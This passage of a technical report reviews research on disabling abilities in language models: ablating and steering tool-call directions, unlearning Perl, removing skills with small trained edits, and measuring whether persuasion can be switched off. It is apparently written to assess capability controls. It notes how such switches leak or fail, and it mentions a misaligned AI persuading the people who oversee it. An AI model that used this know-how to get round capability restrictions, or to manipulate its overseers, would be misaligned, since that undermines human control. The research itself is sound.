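Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, had the larger increase of the two models that called tools more often after directional ablation. Its call rate rose from 0.37 to 0.90. To find out why, Chen and colleagues clamped the component along v at a series of values c = m + ts, where m is the component's usual mean at the end of a prompt, s is its standard deviation, and t is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean. They ran each setting on 150 questions.

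| Setting | Qwen3-4B call rate | Gemma-4-E4B call rate |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Clamp at t = −2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Clamp at t = −1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Clamp at t = 0 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Clamp at t = +1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Clamp at t = +2 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Directional ablation | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Directional ablation is the clamp for which m + ts = 0, so t = −m/s. In both models m is negative, so t is positive, at 1.3 for Gemma and 2.1 for Qwen. Gemma's call rate was 0.87 when clamped at +1 and 1.00 at +2, so linear interpolation predicts about 0.91 at +1.3. Ablation gave 0.90. Qwen's call rate under ablation likewise matches its rate when clamped at +2. Ablation therefore acted like a clamp at an unusually high value on every question. Clamping the same direction at t = −2 cut Gemma's call rate to 0.01.

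Zero can be a high value because v is the difference between two averages, which doesn't determine where those averages lie relative to the origin. Setting the component to its mean, a common alternative to zeroing it, wouldn't have worked either, since Gemma called tools more often at t = 0 than with no edit. The only way to find the "off" value is to try several values and measure the behaviour.

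The ablation destroyed information, as it is supposed to. Gemma lost the signal that distinguished questions it could answer from memory, and without it the model nearly always searched. Before the edit, it ran a search for 95 per cent of questions about obscure subjects and 69 per cent of questions about popular ones. Afterwards, those rates were 99 and 97 per cent.

The same group had seen the same reversal a month earlier. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Llama and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models solved problems over several turns and began each turn with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". For each tool, the researchers extracted a direction leading from the tool's heading towards "Reasoning", measured at the marker that opens a heading. Adding this direction reduced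 tool use in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, and projecting it out increased tool use in all 15. On questions about current facts, for instance, projecting it out raised Llama-3.1-8B's tool use from 2.05 calls per question to 3.87.

### One verb and one vector

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a model that has lost this information would call a tool by default. They base it on pairs of prompts that differ in one word. For example, Qwen3-8B, when offered a tool for writing files, opens a tool call if asked to "write" a function but replies in text if asked to "discuss" the same function. They built 500 such pairs for each of seven models, keeping only pairs that showed this contrast, and used 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

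They located the decision by activation patching, which copies part of the network's activity from one run into another and lets the remaining layers continue. They ran the "discuss" prompt, replaced the residual stream at one layer and one token with its value from the "write" prompt, and checked whether the reply opened with a call. In early layers, the replacement produced a call only at the verb. By layer 24, replacing the vector at the last token of the prompt was enough to produce a call on every held-out "discuss" prompt.

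The tool-call vector u is the average difference at that point:

u = mean of (h on the execution prompt − h on the analysis prompt)

Execution prompts use verbs such as "write" and "build", and analysis prompts use verbs such as "discuss" and "review". Gong and colleagues subtracted u once, at the last prompt token in layer 24. They call this removal, but in this report's terms it is negative steering. On the held-out execution prompts, the call rate fell from 100 per cent to 0. The average logit of the opening token fell from 32.28 to 24.80, slightly below its 25.11 on analysis prompts. The subtraction therefore gives the model's later layers roughly the state an analysis prompt would have produced.

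To suppress tool calls, the edit has to move the stream nearly all the way to its "discuss" value along u. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues moved it about three quarters of the way and left everything perpendicular to u unchanged, and the model still opened a call on 58 per cent of the execution prompts. The effect also depends on the layer. In a separate control, subtracting a vector fitted at layer 22 left 45.7 per cent of calls, while subtracting one fitted at layer 23 left 12 per cent.

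### A default to call and features that hold it back

An agent's prompt usually contains role instructions, a list of tools, and a template for writing tool calls. Gong and colleagues left out different parts of the prompt and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would begin its response with a tool call. They also compared analysis verbs with neutral ones such as "handle" and "process".

| Parts of the prompt present | Neutral request | Analysis request |
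|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and template, no tool list | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool list, no template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

When the user's message contains a task, the template alone makes a tool call almost certain, even if the prompt describes no tools. Greetings and empty messages never made a call the most likely opening. Adding the tool list makes the model responsive to the wording of the request. The template's effect is a problem for a switch, because a customer who writes the harness also writes the template, and so controls much of the tendency that the switch has to overcome.

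Gong and colleagues then looked for what analysis verbs do to this tendency. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so that each feature corresponds to something the layer adds to the stream. They scored each feature by its contribution to the difference between the two kinds of prompt:

κ = (mean activity on execution prompts − mean activity on analysis prompts) × (d·û)

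Here d is the direction the feature writes and û is the tool-call vector scaled to length 1. A feature gets a positive score if it is more active on execution prompts and pushes towards a call, or if it is more active on analysis prompts and pushes away from a call, because both factors are then negative. Features that were more active on analysis prompts accounted for about twice as much of the total as the rest, and outweighed the rest in all seven models. One of the features at layer 23 favours words such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing".

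If such features suppress tool calls, ablating them should produce more calls. Gong and colleagues ablated the five strongest of 655,360 features, and the call rate on unchanged analysis prompts rose from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent. When they instead ablated five random features from the same layers, the rate was 2.5 per cent.

A developer who ranks features by the size of their effect on tool calls, ignoring its sign, would put these suppressors near the top, and ablating them would make the model call tools more. The finding also suggests an explanation for the Gemma result, although Gong and colleagues did not study that model. If much of the signal along the direction discourages calls, erasing it leaves the default set by the prompt. Gong and colleagues compare this to refusal, where a signal also overrides a strong default. Ablating that signal makes a model comply, which is why directional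 ablation works well for removing refusals but badly for removing tool calls.

The obvious alternative is to ablate the components that promote a tool call, but these seem to be widely spread in larger models. Gong and colleagues searched four Qwen3 models for a core of 18 to 20 components behind the decision to call a tool, then replaced the core's outputs on execution prompts with those from the matching analysis prompts. This removed 98 per cent of the difference in the model's score for calling between the two kinds of prompt at 1.7 billion parameters, 83 per cent at 4 billion, 60 per cent at 8 billion and 41 per cent at 14 billion. Four models from one family are limited evidence, but the results suggest that ablating a short list of components would be less effective in larger models.

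### From single prompts to agent runs

Subtracting the tool-call vector from the coding prompts, with its length adjusted for each new subject, also stopped every call on Qwen3-8B's held-out prompts for web search, database queries and e-mail. Gong and colleagues then wrote requests that contain no instruction, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". On 160 such requests for which Qwen3-8B normally opens a call, subtracting the original vector stopped 93.1 per cent of the calls, and subtracting one and a half times the vector stopped all of them.

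The edit did much worse in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the model has between 16 and 43 tools and a context of roughly 5,000 to 16,000 tokens. Gong and colleagues applied it at 200 decision points, and Qwen3-8B's call rate fell from 99.5 to 63.0 per cent, which means the edit stopped only 36.7 per cent of the calls. The opening token's logit still fell by 5.55 on average, so the vector pushed in the right direction, but in most cases the token had a larger lead than that. A stronger edit might have done better, but Gong and colleagues report only the standard strength for these conversations.

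Their main comparison of the seven models averages the share of calls stopped with the share of text replies turned into calls. The two shares can differ a lot. On τ²-Bench, the vector for Qwen3.5-4B stopped 88.4 per cent of calls but turned only 7.5 per cent of text replies into calls. The table below gives only the share of calls stopped.

| Model | Calls stopped in τ²-Bench | Calls stopped on requests without an instruction | Same requests, random vector 1.5 times as long |
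|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 100% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 93.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 100% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 100% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 100% | 73.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 100% | 5.4% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 35.5% | 27.5% |

Success on one kind of prompt is a poor guide to success on another. IBM's Granite had one of the best results in the long conversations but by far the worst on the short requests. The τ²-Bench figures for Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral are a weaker test of transfer because their vectors already came from customer-service conversations. A large push in a random direction can also stop many calls (last column). For Qwen3.5-9B it stopped nearly three quarters of them, so some of the apparent control may just be disruption.

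An agent makes many decisions in one run, and small leaks add up. If each decision independently has a probability p of producing a call in spite of the switch, the chance of at least one call in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Qwen3-8B's 93.1 per cent suppression leaves a 6.9 per cent chance of a tool call at each decision. Over 20 decisions, the chance of at least one call is 1 − 0.931²⁰, or about 76 per cent. The best figure in the τ²-Bench column leaves a 3 per cent chance at each decision, which still gives 46 per cent over 20. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over 20 decisions, the model could make no more than about one call per 2,000 decisions. To be 95 per cent confident of that, a tester would need around 6,000 decisions without a call, ten times as many as Chen and colleagues' 600 questions.

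Real decisions aren't independent. If the leaks are concentrated in a few kinds of request, most runs will have none and a few will have many, and the average user is safer than the formula implies. But someone who wants a tool call can keep making those requests. An agent that fails to get what it needs may also try again, which adds decisions to the run.

The heading study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to measuring this directly, because the edit stayed available throughout each multi-turn solution. On mathematics problems, the five models' tool calls fell from 1.55–3.90 per problem to 0.13–0.82. On questions about current facts, the models still made 1.12–1.90 calls per question, and Mistral-Nemo's rate barely changed (1.19 before, 1.20 after). The edit therefore stopped many calls that the models could do without, but far fewer of those they needed. That is useful for saving money,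 but removing an ability would require stopping the calls the models need. The study used a single fixed strength, so a stronger edit might have removed more calls.

### Switching off a single tool

A provider might want to turn off e-mail and leave search on. The direction from the August experiments can't do this, because it suppresses calls to tools in general. Chen and colleagues extracted it with three tools, then tried it on six others, including e-mail, translation and a weather service. At α = −2, the log-probability of opening a call fell by between 20 and 27 nats for all six. For five of them, the shared direction suppressed calls more strongly than a direction extracted from that tool's own queries.

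Models also represent individual tools separately. In the heading study, the cosines between the directions for running code, searching and asking the user ranged from 0.32 to 0.64, where 1 means identical directions. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found partial overlap between directions for different kinds of tool, from 0.03 for search and translation to 0.42 for code and translation, where a direction's overlap with itself is 1. Given these overlaps, subtracting one tool's direction will usually also reduce activation along other tools' directions. Only counting calls to those other tools can show how many it would stop.

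The most detailed work on choosing between tools is *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. Wu and colleagues averaged the stream over two or three example requests for each tool, which gave one vector per tool. To move a call from tool a to tool b, they added the difference:

h′ = h + α (mean for b − mean for a)

Fifteen tools form 210 ordered pairs. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the edited model named the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs. When the edit used random vectors of the same length, the model did so in at most three pairs.

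This redirects calls but doesn't stop them. The prompts in these experiments already contained the opening of a call, so the model had to name a tool and couldn't reply in text instead. A provider could in principle redirect e-mail calls to a dummy tool, but a method that works only 56 to 78 per cent of the time would be a poor safeguard. In stored customer-service conversations, the three models tested switched tools in only 31 to 43 per cent of trials.

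Some of the failures occurred because the main experiments edited the last layer once, just before the tool's name, and such an edit can change only the first token of the name. A request for "get_weather" therefore can't become a request for "get_news", because both names begin with the token "get". None of the eight models switched between two such tools. With 150 tools on the list, where many names share a first word, the three models tested produced the full intended name only 20 to 25 per cent of the time.

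At the last layer, the edit does little more than raise the score of the tool's name. For every model, writing the first token of the name into the reply worked on more pairs than steering did. In the middle layers, the vectors carry more than the name, since at least 92 per cent of the switches still occurred after the researchers removed the part of the direction that acts on the names. But a provider who wants to block one named tool can simply ban its name during generation.

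Whether a model calls a tool in response to a request also depends on which tools are available. Gong and colleagues found that the verb "review" led Qwen3-8B to open a call 4 per cent of the time when the only tool wrote files, and 100 per cent of the time when the tool submitted reviews. A vector built by contrasting "write" with "review" would therefore depend on which tool the prompts offered. A provider whose customers bring their own tools can't assume that a switch calibrated on one set of tools will work on another.

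### What the model does instead

A model that doesn't call a tool may instead answer from memory, ask for missing details or say that it can't help. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tracked which of these happened. Qwen3-8B called a tool on 87 test requests that it should have declined because no available tool could answer them. An edit to its activations stopped 52 of the calls. Measuring only the call rate would count all 52 as successes, but the model correctly declined in only 38 of these cases. In the other 14 it made a different mistake, such as answering anyway.

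Li and Li also measured how often their edits harmed decisions that were already correct. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the edits produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but they were applied to 93 decisions that had been correct and made 52 of them wrong. Li and Li applied an edit only when a classifier predicted a particular error from the model's activations. A switch that is always on has no such filter, so it affects every request.

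Accuracy figures from the heading study are harder to interpret. On questions about current facts, Mistral-Small's accuracy fell from 62 to 49 per cent, roughly as expected for a model that searches less. Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 76 to 65.4 per cent, either because it used the code interpreter less or because the edit damaged its reasoning. A comparison with the same model with no tools on its list would distinguish these explanations. The August study has a similar gap because it measured accuracy with working tools only as far as α = −1, half the strength that brought call rates to zero.

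Tatsat and Shater's probes suggested that a model can also represent the need for a tool without calling one. Wang and colleagues found a larger gap between representing the need and acting on it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A classifier trained on the model's activations recognised requests that need a tool almost perfectly, yet the unedited model failed to call one in more than 80 per cent of those cases. Suppressing the call at the last step could similarly leave a model that still represents the need for a tool but doesn't call one.

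### Models that reason first, and people who push back

Most current agents write out some reasoning before they act. Chen and colleagues bypassed the reasoning in models that normally begin with it, because they couldn't read the decision otherwise, and Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left the reasoning in. For each combination of model and benchmark, they took 100 requests on which the model normally called a tool and subtracted a tool-call direction computed just before the reasoning starts.

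The edit stopped far fewer calls than in the other experiments. On Qwen3-4B, as its strength increased, it stopped 10, 26 and 49 per cent of calls on one benchmark, and 6, 12 and 26 per cent on another. On GLM-Z1-9B, it never stopped more than 11 per cent on the first benchmark but stopped up to 58 per cent on the second. When steering changed the decision, the written reasoning often contained a justification for the new one.

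The results suggest that reasoning does not protect the decision from the edit. With reasoning turned off, the strongest edit stopped only 18 and 20 per cent of Qwen3-4B's calls on the two benchmarks. The low figures probably have more to do with the direction, the layer and the choice of requests than with reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues counted only requests that had led to a call, whereas Chen and colleagues' version of Qwen3-4B called a tool on just 7 per cent of questions before any edit.

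The results also depend on how calls are counted. Gong and colleagues counted a call only when the token that opens a call was the most likely first token of the reply. If an edit lowers that token's probability from 0.99 to 0.30 and ordinary text becomes more likely, the call counts as stopped, but a deployed model that samples its replies would still open a call 30% of the time. Calls that begin later in the reply aren't counted either. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by sampling up to 384 tokens, but both studies counted only calls in the model's official format, so they would miss any call written as plain text.

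No one tried to defeat the switch in any of these experiments. Chen and colleagues wrote a system prompt that encourages searching, but they used it only in the runs that stop at α = −1. The complete suppression at α = −2 comes from a prompt that leaves the choice to the model. In Gong and colleagues' template experiment, the prompt by itself moved the probability of a call from almost zero to almost one. These call rates don't show how well a suppressed model would hold up against prompts written to produce calls.

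## Removing programming and persuasion skills

Programming and persuasion are harder to suppress than tool calls. A tool call opens with a special token, so an edit only has to change one decision, but no token marks the start of a working program or a persuasive argument. A Perl script can open with a comment, a variable or a sentence of explanation, and a persuasive reply opens like any other reply. Both skills show over hundreds of tokens, so a developer can't turn them off by making one token improbable.

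Programming and persuasion also depend on abilities that customers want. To write a Perl script, a model has to understand the request, plan the steps and keep track of variables, all of which it also needs for Python. Changing someone's mind about a policy requires recalling facts, arranging them into an argument and answering objections, and a good explanation requires much the same.

Stopping a model from calling a code interpreter doesn't remove its ability to write working code, because it can still print a program in its reply for the user to run. A model with damaged programming skills might also call the interpreter as often as before but send it programs that crash. A tester therefore has to run the programs the model writes, because the call rate can't show whether a developer has removed the skill.

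### Removing Perl from Qwen3-8B

Proud and Fram did this for the programming language Perl, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. Qwen3-8B wrote four programs for each of 33 problems, and they ran every program against unit tests, which check its output automatically. They measured the damage as a normalised loss:

L = 1 − (pass rate after the edit) / (original pass rate)

L is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that solves nothing. In the most closely measured run, the original model's pass rate was 0.939 (124 of 132 programs).

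They did not ablate a list of features. They used unlearning, which means further training to make a model lose chosen knowledge or skills. Their main method was a version of RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the residual stream on the target topic. Apart from averaging over tokens and layers, the training minimises

‖h/n − cu‖² on Perl text + (α/n²) ‖h − h₀‖² on text to preserve

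Here h is the stream in the edited model, h₀ is the stream in the original, n is the stream's usual length on Perl text, and u is a random direction. The constant c sets how far the training pushes the stream along u, and α sets how strongly it protects other text. The effect is a little like clamping the whole stream to a meaningless value, but only on Perl text.

When Proud and Fram trained all 36 layers this way, the model's Perl got worse slowly and then collapsed. At step 367 it still solved 0.455 of the problems, which gives L = 1 − 0.455/0.939 = 0.52. Six steps later it solved 0.114, and L was 0.88. The number of working programs had only halved over more than 360 steps, then fell from 60 to 15 in six.

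Part of the explanation may be that a program fails if any essential part of it is wrong. If a program has 100 tokens that all have to be right, and each is right with probability q, the program works with probability q¹⁰⁰. Lowering q from 99.2 to 97.8 per cent then cuts the pass rate from about 0.45 to 0.11. There was probably another cause too, because in a pilot run that also edited all 36 layers, most failures were truncated or empty replies. The model had largely stopped writing programs, which is poor evidence that it no longer knew Perl.

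A sudden collapse makes it hard to know when to stop training. Running unit tests at every step is slow, so a developer would prefer to track a faster measure, such as the probability the model assigns to correct solutions. Proud and Fram tested this measure in 20 runs with three methods and found that similar drops in probability came with very different losses of working code. With RepNoise, which pushes activity on the target topic towards random noise, L jumped in a single step from 0.55–0.64 to 0.76–0.93 in all eight runs. With negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the target answers, L was only 0.08 to 0.15 after the drop.

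### Bash breaks first

Proud and Fram also limited the collateral damage the edit could cause. Among other limits, any drop in the pass rate for Python or for Bash, the language of the Unix command line, had to be less than 0.10. In the RepNoise runs, the drop in the Bash pass rate later reached 0.20 to 0.25.

Proud and Fram then tried to stop the all-layer version of RMU at the right moment in five new runs, using a quick test of whether the model still recognised correct Perl. Three of the five broke the Bash limit before they had removed enough Perl. In five more runs, they added Bash to the text that the training protects, with half of the protected code in Bash and half in Python, but all five broke the Bash limit first. The two groups of runs are not a controlled comparison, so we can't conclude that protecting Bash made things worse, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. Removing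 Perl may have damaged the model's Bash skills because Perl borrowed much of its syntax from Unix shells.

Editing fewer layers disrupted the model less. When Proud and Fram trained only layer 6, the model's Perl skill declined smoothly, and its failed programs were still recognisably Perl. They compared six choices of layers, with five runs each, and looked for a saved checkpoint that had lost enough Perl skill without breaking any limit. All five single-layer runs had such a checkpoint, while each choice with more layers had one in at most two of its five runs.

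This success is limited. The target was a normalised loss of about one half, which a margin for error raised to 0.56. A model that just met it would still solve 0.44 × 0.939, or about 41 per cent, of the problems. Proud and Fram also chose the checkpoints after seeing the test results, and all five models regained at least half of the lost performance after fine-tuning on eight examples. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the sets of layers also differed in position and in how strongly the training acted on them. In the pilot runs, editing layers 6, 18 and 30 led to a collapse, while editing layers 4, 7 and 11 produced no steady decline.

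These edits target whole layers. Proud and Fram tested whether first finding the relevant parts of the network works better, though they used facts rather than Perl. In a model with 67 million parameters, they split the weights into components and searched for those whose removal would erase one fact and nothing else. Weak edits left the fact in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. The search sometimes selected exactly the same components for different facts. In Qwen3-1.7B, deleting the components linked to certain film directors lowered accuracy on those directors from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before accuracy on other film facts fell. An untargeted edit removed far more, but Proud and Fram didn't check its side effects at that level of removal.

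The researchers suspect that ordinary training scatters related concepts across shared parameters. If so, a better search method may not help much, and a developer would have to keep the skill separate from the start. Other researchers have tried this with a removable module for the programming language Lisp.

### Twenty-four skills in a small model

Some skills do seem to come out more cleanly. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove 24 skills, one at a time, from a version of Llama-3.2 with one billion parameters. They left the original weights alone and added a small trained correction to each matrix:

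W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B and A are thin matrices of rank r = 2, so each correction can write to only two directions. The training lowers log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer) on the target skill and penalises any effect the correction has on general text. None of the 24 skills is programming, so the study has no results on code. The nearest is arithmetic.

The table shows some of the results. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 11.1 before the edits. The last column shows the average score on a separate test of all 24 skills, which was 0.497 before the edits.

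| Skill removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Average over 24 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 11.1 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.2 | 0.480 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 11.3 | 0.460 |
| Common sense reasoning | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.4 | 0.379 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 17.2 | 0.426 |
| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0% | 13.6 | 0.413 |
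| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.6 | 0.415 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.0 | 0.519 |
| Mean of all 24 edits | 67.5% | 41.6% | 13.9 | 0.472 |

Removing arithmetic appears to do almost no damage to the model's general text, while the edit for language generation damaged it severely and still left most of the target skill. Fu and colleagues warn that skills involving a lot of free writing rely on broad, shared circuitry and are inherently harder to isolate. Programming and persuasion both consist of writing at length, which suggests they would also be hard to remove cleanly. Proud and Fram allow general-text loss to rise by at most 0.05 nats per token, which corresponds here to a perplexity of about 11.7. Twelve of the 24 edits exceed that limit.

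Even the clean results need some caution. Fu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. Random guessing would then score about 50 per cent, so a score of 0 suggests that the model has learned to give the wrong answer the higher probability. It could hardly do so this consistently without keeping some information about which answer is right. Their training formula allows this because it keeps rewarding the model after the two probabilities are equal. The average in the last column is also a weak check on neighbouring skills, since completely destroying one of average strength would lower it by only about 0.02. The test sets are small too, and one extra correct answer out of 40 would produce the apparent gain in spatial reasoning.

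In the study's one useful comparison with ablation, Fu and colleagues used eight existing methods to find the components most important for a skill, then disrupted those components with noise. When the skill was completing sentences with the right name, this raised perplexity from 11.1 to between 19.7 and 210 and at least halved the model's overall score. The trained correction did more damage to the target skill and almost none to performance on general text. Adding noise is a crude way to disable a component, but this result, like the Perl experiments, suggests that finding the important parts of a network doesn't by itself let a developer remove a skill cleanly.

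### Why a developer might restrict persuasion

Persuasion is a different kind of target because its effects occur in other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. A control group had a neutral chat about something else.

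The models were more persuasive than every group of people tested. They moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and had been paid to research them for about eight hours. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control chat, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

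The models' average effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and their effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. But a model can hold far more conversations than a canvasser, and can talk to the same person repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues mention political campaigns, scams and targeted influence operations as possible uses, and say a misaligned AI system might be able to persuade the people who are supposed to oversee it. A developer might reasonably want to sell a model for customer support or coding without also giving every buyer an expert persuader.

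### What steering and probing have found

Much less research has examined how persuasion works inside models. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could make a model try to persuade people without being told to. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 600 claims, ranging from plain facts to conspiracy theories and openly harmful proposals. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and another model judged whether the reply was an attempt to change the user's mind.

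The researchers steered the model with directions for three personas (evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up) and with a direction for persuasion. They computed the persuasion direction from 36 pairs of replies, in which one reply attempted to persuade and the other did not. The personas appeared as expected, but attempts to persuade did not rise reliably, even with the persuasion direction. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. After training on about 1,000 truthful arguments on harmless topics, the model argued for conspiracy theories 59 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent.

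This is only weak evidence that persuasion can't be switched off. Chang and colleagues were trying to increase persuasion, and a direction that fails to promote a behaviour when added might still suppress it when subtracted. They also used only thirty-six pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues computed their tool-call direction from several hundred prompts at each end of a ranking. The study does show that contrasting examples of persuasion with examples of its absence doesn't automatically yield a direction that controls it. It measured only attempts to persuade, so a model that tried less often could have been just as convincing when it did try.

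Probes have been more successful, at least at detection. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained several probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B as it read conversations between a persuader and a listener. The probes could often detect whether the listener had been persuaded, and roughly when. In real conversations about giving to charity, they worked best near the middle, where people usually made up their minds.

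These probes give little reason to expect that ablating the directions they use would make a model less persuasive. The model was reading conversations written by others, and the clearest evidence of success was what the listener said. A direction that tracks whether the listener has agreed need not play any part in producing a good argument. It may not even track agreement precisely. In one example, the probe's estimate rose when a person who had refused to donate ended with "Have a nice day!" Jaipersaud and colleagues did not steer or ablate anything, so their study doesn't show whether the model uses these directions. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, tracing how misleading arguments change a model's own answers through a few attention heads.

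As of December 2026, no published study appears to have suppressed persuasion with an internal edit and measured the effect on people. The closest is a study of companionship by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a direction that made Llama-3.1-70B warmer and more eager to form a relationship when added, and colder and more formal when subtracted. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the model steered at different strengths and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

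Participants found the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but rated them almost equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points (95 per cent interval −1.9 to 2.3). So an internal edit can noticeably change a social behaviour while leaving at least some of the model's other behaviour intact. But the model's behaviour changed steadily with the strength of the edit, while people's attachment peaked at a moderate strength. A developer who calibrated a persuasion switch using only the model's replies could therefore misjudge its effect on readers.

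### Persuading and explaining

Persuasion may be harder to separate from usefulness than warmth is. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' advantage came mostly from how much information they supplied. When the researchers limited one version to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and AI was small and not statistically significant.

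Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 2.6 points to the effect, which was 13.9 points for the uncapped models. If the same relationship held all the way down, an edit that switched off persuasion only by reducing the number of claims would have to leave about one per conversation to bring the effect near zero. The relationship surely doesn't hold that exactly, and a correlation across groups doesn't prove that each claim persuades. Still, a model that barely states any facts would be useless for most purposes, including explaining.

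A provider that controls the service could instead cap message length and speed without changing the model's internals, much as it can leave a tool off the model's list. However, the capped model was still about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater, and the cap would also cut short the answers of customers who only wanted a long explanation.

Persuasion is hard to remove without also removing information, because ordinary answers are full of persuasive techniques. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and had one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the techniques in each reply. Of 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69 per cent of all replies and 82 per cent of replies to requests for simple explanations. The labels are generous, since giving a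 reason counts as a technique, and an edit based on a dataset labelled this way would suppress reasoning.

Chang and colleagues' results include a simpler example. Before any steering or fine-tuning, when users doubted a harmless true claim, their model tried to persuade them of it 91 per cent of the time. Most people would call this correcting a mistake and would want a model to keep doing it.

Targeting only manipulation looks more promising, but it would leave much of the persuasive power that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, because a model can persuade with many apparently relevant facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.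 A developer could in principle try to suppress manipulation and keep rational persuasion, but the two would be hard to tell apart from the text alone. A false claim can look exactly like a true one, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

### Measuring a persuasion switch

Counting suspicious phrases in a model's output is not an adequate test of whether ablation has removed its persuasion skills either. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The results also differed between subjects and countries, so an ablation that reduced a model's influence on political opinions in Britain might not reduce its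 influence on investors in India.

A valid test would have to randomise people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and ask the edited model to be as persuasive as it can. Without that instruction, a low score might only mean that the model doesn't usually try. The test would need at least four groups:

- people who talk to the edited model
- people who talk to the original model with the same instructions
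- people who talk to the original model, capped to the edited model's message length and speed
- people who have a neutral chat

The capped group matters because an edit that merely shortened replies would also reduce persuasion, and a developer could get that result with a word limit. Comparing the edited model with the neutral chat shows how much persuasive ability remains. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, 1,030 conversations with debaters were enough to estimate the debaters' effect to within about 1.5 points, so a study with roughly that many conversations per group could detect a residual effect of a few points. The study should include a real decision, such as a donation, because people can change their stated opinions without acting on them. A follow-up months later would be useful, but it can't replace the immediate measurement, because even an unedited model's effect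 had fallen to about 2 points by then.

The study would also have to test what the edit was supposed to preserve. Testers could ask both models to explain a subject unfamiliar to participants, then quiz the participants on it and check the explanations for errors. Asking people whether they learned anything wouldn't be enough, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments associated inaccurate claims with learning as strongly as they did accurate ones.

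## How the rest of the network compensates for an ablation

An ablation can remove exactly what it targets and still leave the behaviour in place. Suppose a developer finds a component that raises the score of the token opening a search call, and sets its output to zero. The model may go on searching for several reasons:

- Another component already raises the same score, and raises it enough on its own.
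- A later layer produces a different output once the component's contribution is missing, and the new output raises the score.
- The dictionary splits the concept over several features, and the developer ablated only one of them.
- Other tokens still carry the same information, and a later attention head copies it back.
- Part of the signal lies in activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which feature subtraction doesn't touch.

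The remedy depends on the cause. Ablating more features helps if the dictionary has split the concept across several of them, for example, but it doesn't affect activity outside the dictionary.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

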